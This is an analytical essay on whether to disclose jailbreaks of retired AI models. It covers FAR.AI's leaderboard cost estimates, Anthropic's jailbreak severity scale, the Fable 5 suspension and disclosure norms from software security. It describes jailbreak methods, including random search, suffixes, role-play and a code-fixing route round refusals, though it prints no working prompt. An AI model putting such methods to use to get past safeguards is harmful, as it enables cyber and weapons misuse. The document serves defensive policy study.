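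To count as a universal jailbreak in a field such as explosives, a combination had to get real answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests, or 54 of 72. Half of the requests were technical questions and half openly stated a harmful purpose. A combination that worked on every technical question would still have to work on half of the openly malicious requests.

The high threshold identifies jailbreaks that an attacker can reuse at each step of a plan, but it leaves out narrow jailbreaks, which can also be dangerous. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals one key step in making a complicated weapon. The leaderboard can't show whether attackers already have a jailbreak of this kind.

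The dollar figures for Grok and Gemini are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, describes them as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not of its market price. Someone without the tools would have more work to do, while an expert could spend less by choosing better combinations.

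The amounts also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyber requests alone, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 was $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tries each candidate on eight requests and then tests the promising ones on about a hundred more. That estimate was $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

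The ranking doesn't hold equally in every field. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to answer such requests could therefore add much more harm than publishing another for cyberattacks.

The team is 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it by this kind of search would cost at least $14,000. The search used only fixed prompts, not methods that keep adjusting a prompt in response to the model's answers. Those methods cost more but can work better against well-protected models.

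Some attackers could therefore find a jailbreak that the leaderboard missed. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A government intelligence agency could pay for that much expert work, but most criminals would probably look for an easier model. Publication therefore helps less skilled attackers most, because they are the least likely to have an equally good jailbreak already.

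The leaderboard also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. Timm and colleagues checked that they were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. In an earlier experiment described by Gleave, researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions, and jailbreaking them then reduced their accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. A jailbreak that produced poor answers from a retired model could therefore produce good ones from its successor.

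AI agents now find new attacks too, and CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions training AI attackers by reinforcement learning. So attackers will probably depend less on what researchers publish.

### How long a fix takes

Developers can sometimes block a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government acted on Amazon's report. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Gleave explains that retraining the main model is slow and expensive, while retraining a separate filter is cheap. A developer that relies mostly on the model's own refusals may therefore take longer to block a jailbreak.

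Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are urgent. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had reported what it considered severe universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that fixing them was not on its roadmap. Another developer treated the same kind of output as a top priority. If a jailbreak works on both companies' models, attackers can keep using it until the slower company fixes it.

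Retirement can lengthen the delay before a fix, because a developer that never investigated the jailbreak may start work only when somebody shows that it affects a newer model. If the developer first learns this from a public post, attackers can use the jailbreak until the fix is ready.

Copies of open-weight models may never be fixed. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that one shared prompt can enable widespread misuse indefinitely, even by people with little skill. But attackers usually have alternatives. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak a leading open-weight model.

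### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
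- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

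Publication raises a jailbreak's discoverability score. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and a public one gets the full score. A jailbreak can therefore become more severe when a researcher posts it, even though the model hasn't changed. A jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public already has the full score, so posting it doesn't change the rating.

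The form of publication may matter too. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher for ease of weaponisation than one that needs skilled prompting and many attempts. A researcher who turns a fragile technique into a reliable template before publishing it could raise its score.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0, because anyone can read the tutorials.

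Anthropic's view of the jailbreak that Amazon found also rests on what attackers could already do with other tools. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. It says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every model it tested could do the same. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but comparing the jailbroken model with other available models is the right test, and outside researchers can run it too.

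Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show that severity can fall over time. In its example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. The same finding today would give them no gain, because attackers can already get it from any security scanner.

Newer and cheaper tools can probably do whatever a retired model could, which seems to support publishing its jailbreaks. F5 reports that the capability gap between open and closed models is narrowing, which would reduce the value of jailbreaking any particular closed model.

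In the Log4Shell example, the model's output stays the same, but a jailbreak that also works on a successor gives access to whatever the successor can do. Suppose a jailbreak made a retired model find simple software flaws that any scanner now detects. If the same jailbreak makes the successor find flaws that no scanner detects, its capability gain has grown over time. A researcher should therefore score the jailbreak on the most capable live model it works on.

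Because the CJS scale adds scores rather than multiplying estimates, a high score on one axis can partly make up for a low score on another, unless the capability gain is zero. The scale has no axis for the time before a fix, although assessors can raise the level if a jailbreak will take a long time to patch. It also covers only cyberattacks. The scale is useful for comparing jailbreaks, but a researcher still has to estimate separately how much harm publication would add.

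The industry has not settled on one standard for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own system in November. That system rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws.

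### Whether attackers save their best jailbreaks

If skilled attackers keep their best jailbreaks secret, a researcher may wrongly assume that nobody else has a particular one. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers have a reason to keep them secret, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, while waiting may let the attacker use it on a more capable model.

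The essay expresses this trade-off as a formula. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let d be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what an attacker can gain, so a jailbreak worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with using it immediately, the expected value of waiting t months is

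2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it would be worth. The value is highest when t = h/ln 2 − d, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If this value of t is negative, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

For d, the essay uses 4.3 months, a recent estimate of how often the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles. The formula then gives these results:

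| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The argument depends mostly on the half-life, and the essay includes no measurement of it for jailbreaks. It cites an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but software doesn't change the way a model does when its developer retrains and replaces it. The jailbreaks described under "Whether written jailbreaks carry over to later versions and other developers" had very different lifespans. With a half-life of six months, waiting gains the attacker only about 20%, which may not be worth the trouble.

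An attacker also has little reason to save a jailbreak that is cheap to replace. Jailbreaks for weakly protected models may last, but anyone with the right tools can find another for a few hundred dollars. Jailbreaks for the best-protected models are hard to replace, but they may not last because developers are improving those models' safeguards quickly. Saving a jailbreak makes most sense when it is both rare and likely to survive those improvements.

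Attackers can use a jailbreak sparingly and still save it for later. Gleave allows for this and compares jailbreaks to secret software flaws, which an attacker can exploit quietly against a few targets but will probably lose by attacking millions.

According to the essay, some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but it doesn't identify any stockpile. The known cases involve people using or publicising jailbreaks. Cambridge research discussed in The Cognitive Revolution found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members of different cells in jailbreaking. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. These cases don't rule out hoarding, since a group that hides its jailbreaks would be hard to observe.

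Attackers may also be using jailbreaks without anyone noticing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that has Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse after it replies. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. So if nobody has seen attackers use a particular jailbreak, that is weak evidence that they don't have it. The article also reports that AI-driven attacks have spread from suspected state-sponsored groups to criminals and hacktivists.

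If attackers are saving a jailbreak for future models, publishing it would give them nothing new and might prompt developers to block it. A private report could also prompt a fix, without giving the jailbreak to everyone else. The possibility of hoarding is therefore a good reason to report an old jailbreak to developers, but not to publish it before they have fixed it.

### Harmful outputs

The material that a jailbreak produces should be judged separately, because it stays dangerous without the model and an AI developer can't fix it. The risk of publishing it depends mainly on whether attackers can already get the same information elsewhere.

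Anthropic allows a single output to raise a jailbreak's severity level, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a new, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbroken model finds one, publishing the transcript would expose everyone who uses the software, even after the model is retired. The researcher has to report the vulnerability to the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing.

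Other dangerous information may have no equivalent fix. Gleave hopes AI will help programmers rewrite software to be more secure, but he points out that nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. A retired model's correct answer to a question about biological weapons could therefore remain dangerous for many years.

Confirming that an answer is correct can make it more dangerous. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an attacker needs expertise to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. A paper that prints several answers and reports which ones experts considered workable would let an attacker without that expertise pick out the good ones.

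Test materials can also contain dangerous information. Timm and colleagues used scoring guides that list what a harmful answer should contain, which they compiled from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. Publishing such a guide could reveal much of what the safeguards are meant to withhold. Gleave warns that in biology, even a detailed question can show an attacker which experiment an expert considers dangerous. The team's public example of a technical biology question omits the names of the bacteria and the biological component. A researcher who removes the prompt and the model's answers from a paper should therefore also check the test questions and scoring guides in its appendix.

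## What publication would give the public

People who want jailbreak details published usually have one of five purposes, most of which don't require the public to have the working prompt.

| Purpose | What the public needs | Who needs the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a developer's safety claims | Success rates, model versions, dates and scoring rules | An independent tester |
| Learning how long a known flaw stayed open | Dates of the report, the fix and any retests | Whoever runs the retests |
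| Investigating past harm or supporting a lawsuit | Enough to know that the flaw existed | Investigators, the parties and the court |
| Training defences | No details | Developers and makers of filters |
| Replicating research | Methods and results | Other researchers |

Retiring a closed model makes disclosure easier for its developer, because the model no longer has customers to lose. But it also makes the jailbreak prompt less useful as evidence, because nobody outside the company can run it on the model again.

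### Checking a developer's safety claims

Suppose a developer says its safeguards block a certain jailbreak 99% of the time. While the model is running, an outsider who has the prompt can check this by trying it 1,000 times. About ten attempts should succeed, so if 200 do, the claim is wrong. Someone who has only the published results has to trust whoever ran the test.

Outsiders can still read a published prompt after the model is retired and judge whether it asks for anything harmful. Huang and colleagues found that some published methods succeed partly because they soften the request, which a success rate alone would not show.

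A few experts could do this reading in confidence if the public and the parties trust them. A dispute over a jailbreak in June 2026 showed how hard that can be to arrange.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and told Anthropic.

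On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

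The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., did not explain the threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes another official who called export controls "a last resort".

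Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so even the developer was not certain what evidence the government had used.

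Anthropic had shown this report to Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She published her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

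Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later explained that Fable 5's safeguards deliberately blocked some probably harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and that the technique had got past the safeguards within this margin. On that account, the technique was a minor jailbreak.

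Few people could judge the report for themselves. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and she acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They could reasonably argue from experience that other models had similar abilities, but they couldn't rule out that the report contained something worse.

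The choice of reviewer became part of the dispute. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had selected her, and Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". The government and Anthropic also had no agreed scale for a jailbreak's severity, though Anthropic later tried to establish one.

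The public accounts leave at least one important detail unclear. Moussouris described scripts that tested patches, but Anthropic also mentioned code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. They may be describing the same output, because a script can test a patch by trying to trigger the original flaw. Someone with the transcript could quickly resolve this.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the technique.

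Moussouris had warned that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The claim that it could not be fixed looks too strong, since Anthropic says the new classifier nearly always blocks the technique. But the warning about defenders was right. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and Moussouris describes the harm to defenders in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

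Lawmakers also struggled to learn the basis for the decision. Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter to Lutnick that described his order using "publicly available accounts". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Senator Mark Warner called for a transparent process with consistent standards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit, requested records from four government bodies in August and then went to court, apparently over the same episode.

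Moussouris's description let outsiders check part of Anthropic's defence. Even without Amazon's exact prompts, they could give other models code with known flaws and see whether those models found and fixed them. But they couldn't repeat the experiment on Fable 5 while it was suspended, and it returned with different safeguards. Once a model is retired, outsiders can never repeat such an experiment on it.

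### How long a flaw stayed open

The public can work out how long a developer took to fix a jailbreak without seeing the prompt. They need the dates on which the developer received the report, confirmed it and deployed a fix, along with the versions affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish the time to fix for each model, so that the public can compare companies.

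Even for Fable 5, the public record is incomplete. The date of the fix is known, but Kahn reported that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. The public can therefore work out how quickly Anthropic responded to the government, but not to Amazon.

Retiring a model can make its developer look faster at fixing jailbreaks than it was. Suppose a company fixes nine jailbreaks in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, until it retires the model. If it reports only the jailbreaks it fixed, its average is ten days. Counting all ten gives 29 days, and even this treats retirement as a fix. A fair record would list the tenth jailbreak separately as unresolved and keep counting the days if it also works on the successor.

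Someone has to use the jailbreak prompt to confirm that the fix worked. The original finder can do this while the model is running and publish only the dates and success rates. Testing can't start after the model is retired, so a finder who wants a reliable history has to retest periodically before then.

### Past harm and lawsuits

If someone used a jailbroken model to plan an attack, investigators would want to know what the attacker typed, what the model answered and whether anyone had already warned the developer. They couldn't learn this from general success rates. Investigators and courts would need the actual prompt and reply, but they could examine them confidentially.

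Publication could still help people who don't know that they have a claim. An announcement of when a model was vulnerable, and to what kind of misuse, might lead a victim to ask for records. The announcement would not need to include the prompt.

Even if the model were still running, repeating the attack would be weak evidence of what happened on a particular day, because replies vary and developers change their filters. The original conversation is much better evidence, but it may not be kept for long. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. If the company keeps a conversation no longer than that, and the harm is discovered two months later, the only remaining transcript may be the attacker's.

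Developers may have reasons not to create such records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's documentation of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could a disorganised or understaffed team. Ignoring a report can also increase a developer's legal risk, because the sender keeps a copy that might show the developer was warned.

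Developers also rate the severity of reports about their own models, often using unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages understatement, because companies like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. They recommend letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and published statistics would include that decision.

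Retirement removes only some of these pressures. The developer no longer has to protect sales of the old model, but it may still face a lawsuit over what the model did. A record of slow fixes could also embarrass it while it is selling a successor. A developer that refuses to discuss a retired model's jailbreak may be protecting the public, itself or both. A researcher should therefore ask which live systems the details would endanger.

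### Training defences

Someone training a filter to recognise jailbreaks needs real examples. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) showed that recent examples can help a great deal, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the team used archived votes to simulate how each jailbreak spread.

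A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team then retrained a detector every week, adding the detector's own labels for new prompts to its training data as if they were correct. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no new human labels after the first month. The retrained detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

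Weekly retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. To catch completely new ones, the team built a second system that separates the jailbreak text from the harmful request and tries that text with other harmful questions. If a model answers them, the text is probably a jailbreak. This system caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed, including adversarial suffixes, but produced more false alarms.

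These results support sharing jailbreaks with the people who train filters more than they support publishing them. A developer can collect new examples from its own users' requests, as the weekly method assumes. Publication mainly helps smaller developers and academics who can't see those requests. Piet and colleagues could build their collection only because people had posted jailbreaks openly. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. If attackers can study the same examples as the defenders, they may find wording that the detector misses.

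A jailbreak for a retired model is useful training material if people still use it or something like it, so its value probably falls as attackers move to other techniques. Developers can get most of the benefit by exchanging examples privately. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Developers outside the agreement would need another source of examples.

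### Whether new jailbreak papers teach much

Other researchers usually need the exact prompt to replicate a jailbreak experiment. But if the experiment used only a closed model that has since been retired, they can't repeat it even with the prompt. They can try the prompt on a newer model, though a failure there wouldn't show that the original result was wrong. Including at least one open-weight model in the original experiment avoids this problem.

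People also disagree about whether most of these experiments are worth repeating. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine learning conference, compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for higher accuracy. It argues that most new papers raise attack success rates slightly without explaining anything new about why models fail. Researchers already know that role-play and encoded text can defeat safeguards, so another fictional scenario or encoding adds little.

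The essay points out that researchers still test models with Zou and colleagues' original suffix method, not its slightly improved successors. If the improvements had revealed much, researchers would probably have adopted them. The essay also dismisses papers that change a blocked attack slightly and show that it works again, because researchers already know that patching against one version of an attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. It recommends studying attacks that defeat a defence its makers consider robust, or that exploit a new kind of system.

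By this standard, a new role-play prompt for a retired model has very little scientific value. An attack that broke a supposedly robust defence could still matter after the model is retired, since other models may use the same defence. The explanation of why the attack worked would be the valuable part, but it may also be more useful to attackers than the prompt. Scientific importance therefore strengthens the case for publishing something, but it is also a reason to take more care over disclosure.

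The essay includes several replies from colleagues. One is that incremental work trains new researchers and builds shared knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The author largely agrees but would prefer that researchers work on more promising problems. Another reply is that models are becoming more robust in practice. The author attributes most of this improvement to closed systems with many components, and warns that these systems also make it harder for outsiders to measure progress.

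Another argument for publication is that shared attacks let researchers compare defences. Piet and colleagues tested several detectors on the same collection of jailbreaks, setting each to flag 1% of harmless requests. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, while their continuously retrained detector missed 0.2%. If each team had chosen its own jailbreaks, nobody could have known whether the lower miss rate came from a better detector or easier attacks.

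This is a good argument for maintaining a common test set, but a weaker one for publishing every new jailbreak. A test set needs enough variety to represent real attacks, and occasional updates as those attacks change. Its organisers can keep some prompts private and run other teams' detectors on them, so that no one can train a detector on those prompts. A retired model's jailbreak belongs in the public part only if tests show that it no longer works on live models.

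### What could replace a rerun

When a closed model is gone, outsiders need another way to check what it did. The simplest is a log, made before the shutdown, of the prompts and replies for each reported jailbreak, along with the notes a careful tester keeps for every run. The finder and the developer could each keep a copy and publish its hash so that others could detect later changes. A hash can't show that the log was complete or accurate, so it helps if both sides agree on the contents before the shutdown.

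A developer that has kept the weights could let a reviewer run the jailbreak on the developer's computers, without giving anyone a copy of the model. This would be better than a log for answering new questions, such as whether a small change in wording would have worked. But the weights alone don't reproduce the service people used. Fable 5's safeguards changed within three weeks of its launch, so a reviewer repeating Amazon's test would also need the original classifiers and settings. Developers would have to preserve those along with each model.

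An independent verifier could examine the confidential material and publish a verdict. Government institutes have the expertise and often already have access. Anthropic promised in June to let designated government partners test new models and their safeguards before broad release, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong.

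But the same department had imposed the export controls, so it was a party to the dispute. A verifier would be more credible if developers, researchers and the government had accepted it before any particular jailbreak came up. It would also need to publish specific findings, such as that a jailbreak got useful answers to 41 of 50 requests on a named version, and that weaker public models gave equivalent answers to 38 of those 41. In the Fable 5 case, the public could have learned from figures like these how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, without seeing a prompt.

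## How the security industry treats flaws in unsupported software

Researchers keep finding flaws in software that its makers no longer support. The security industry usually publishes these flaws even when no fix will come, mainly because people still use the products and need to know about the danger. That reason doesn't apply to a closed model that no longer runs anywhere. The industry's experience is more relevant when an old product shares code with a newer one, or when copies stay in use for years.

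### How disclosure deadlines arose

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who objected that attackers would not need 45 days. Paller also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline is still in force. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a shorter deadline would not help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Keeping unfixed flaws quiet would not work either, since researchers who see no progress often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

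The more common 90-day deadline comes largely from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. In 2015, Google extended the team's deadline to the whole company (Google, 2015). By July 2025, Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch.

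AI is now shortening disclosure periods. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that language models help attackers find the same flaws that researchers find, and work out how to exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the patch. Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

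Anthropic, which also reports flaws in other organisations' software, is making a similar change. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies from 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Yet Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks of its own models without consent, even after they are resolved. A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work elsewhere, which may justify the difference, but the difference also serves Anthropic's interests.

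### What happens when no fix will come

CERT/CC has no separate deadline for unsupported products. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises that once a vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act, the reporter may publish without coordinating further. The same applies if the vendor has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If the two never agreed on a date, the reporter should wait until six weeks after the vendor's last reply. CERT/CC suggests sending a silent vendor a copy a few days before publication to give it a last chance to prepare.

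When a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero makes its technical report public with the label "WontFix". The team reasons that if the vendor doesn't treat the problem as a security flaw, the usual limits on discussing security flaws don't apply. Project Zero last updated this guidance in July 2025, before it announced the new deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly allows the security company to abandon its usual timeline if a vendor does not intend to fix a flaw or issue an advisory.

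The CVE Program runs the international catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw an ID number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, recommend that the organisations assigning these numbers include flaws in unsupported products. The rules require them to add the tag "unsupported-when-assigned" if no affected product still receives fixes. The program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020) does not oblige vendors to test or repair such products, but a vendor that refuses to assign a number can't stop someone else from assigning one.

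| Organisation | Usual deadline | If the vendor won't fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The reporter may publish |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | The team publishes the technical details |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | The deadline may no longer apply |
| CVE Program | None | The flaw can still get an ID number |

### The case for publishing

People who know their old router has a flaw can replace it, disconnect it or move it to a separate network without the vendor's help. During the CVE Program's debate over unsupported products, some participants argued that users should know about such flaws even if they ought to have stopped using the products.

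Secrecy may also protect users less than it seems to. Google argued in 2015 that when its researchers find a flaw in a prominent product, skilled attackers often know about it already. If so, secrecy often hides the flaw from users but not from those attackers.

A third argument is that silence protects the vendor. Chako, a researcher at the security company Pentera, describes reporting a flaw that the vendor confirmed and rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The vendor then said its submission terms prohibited disclosure indefinitely, and it declined to request a CVE number. Chako doesn't name the product, so readers can't check the account, but the terms resemble those of some jailbreak bounty programmes.

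The threat of publication can also change a vendor's mind. In November 2018, Simon Kenin of Trustwave reported flaws in four Lifesize video-conferencing products, with working attack code. SecurityWeek reports that Kenin got no reply, tried again in January 2019 and learned that the products had reached end of life. Lifesize said it might address the problem in future releases for devices it still supported.

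The day before Kenin planned to publish, Lifesize announced that customers could get a fix from its support team. Kenin then published the advisory but held back the attack code for another two weeks to give customers time to install the fix.

The timing strongly suggests that the planned publication prompted Lifesize to act, though the company didn't say so. "End of life" had described a business decision, and Lifesize could still repair the products. An AI developer can't usefully repair a retired model, but it may be able to protect the successor, and a publication date could prompt it to do so.

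### The case against publishing

Some owners can't act on a warning. The podcast and blog Open Source Security points out that an organisation may depend on old software because newer versions don't work with its other systems, or because a contract requires it. Home users may never hear about the flaw.

Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw has little short-term effect on attackers, because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, completing the rest takes considerable skill, and the patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. Unsupported products get no patch, so attackers have years to complete the attack. The argument about skill is also weaker for simple devices such as routers, where a single flaw can be enough to take control.

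Publishing the details of a flaw helps unskilled attackers most. Rapid7 (2022), a security company that favours publication, accepts that withholding the details keeps out casual attackers. It considers this benefit smaller than the harm to defenders, who need the details to decide which patches to install first. But the owners of an unsupported product have no patch to install, so they lose less if the details stay private.

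In June 2021, attackers erased the files on many My Book Live storage drives, which Western Digital had last updated in 2015. Researchers had published a serious flaw in the drives well before the attack, but Western Digital had not fixed it because it no longer supported the drives. The attackers also used a second, unpublished flaw to reset drives without a password.

Publishing the first flaw had not led to a fix, and many owners had left their drives connected to the internet. But keeping it secret might not have saved their files, because the attackers had found the second flaw without a public report.

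### Advisories and exploit code

An advisory identifies a flaw and the products it affects, while exploit code lets people use the flaw. Researchers can publish either without the other, and many disputes about disclosure are about exploit code.

Project Zero took this separation further in a trial that began in July 2025. According to Willis (2025), the team names the vendor, the product and its planned publication date within about a week of reporting a flaw. It releases no technical details until the deadline. Willis expected the early notice to help companies that build the affected component into their own products, since they often wait a long time for the original vendor's fix.

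Defenders can use exploit code too. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from Johannes Kepler University Linz, calls it the best way to test whether a flaw is still open. The post says that a failed exploit doesn't prove the flaw is gone, which is also true of a failed jailbreak. Its other main argument is that studying several exploits together can teach defenders how to block a whole type of attack.

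The first argument is weaker once support ends, because nobody needs to check whether a patch works. Owners could still use the code to find out whether their model is affected or whether a workaround protects it, but few home users would know how. The educational argument still applies, though researchers can learn just as much from exploits for products that people have stopped using.

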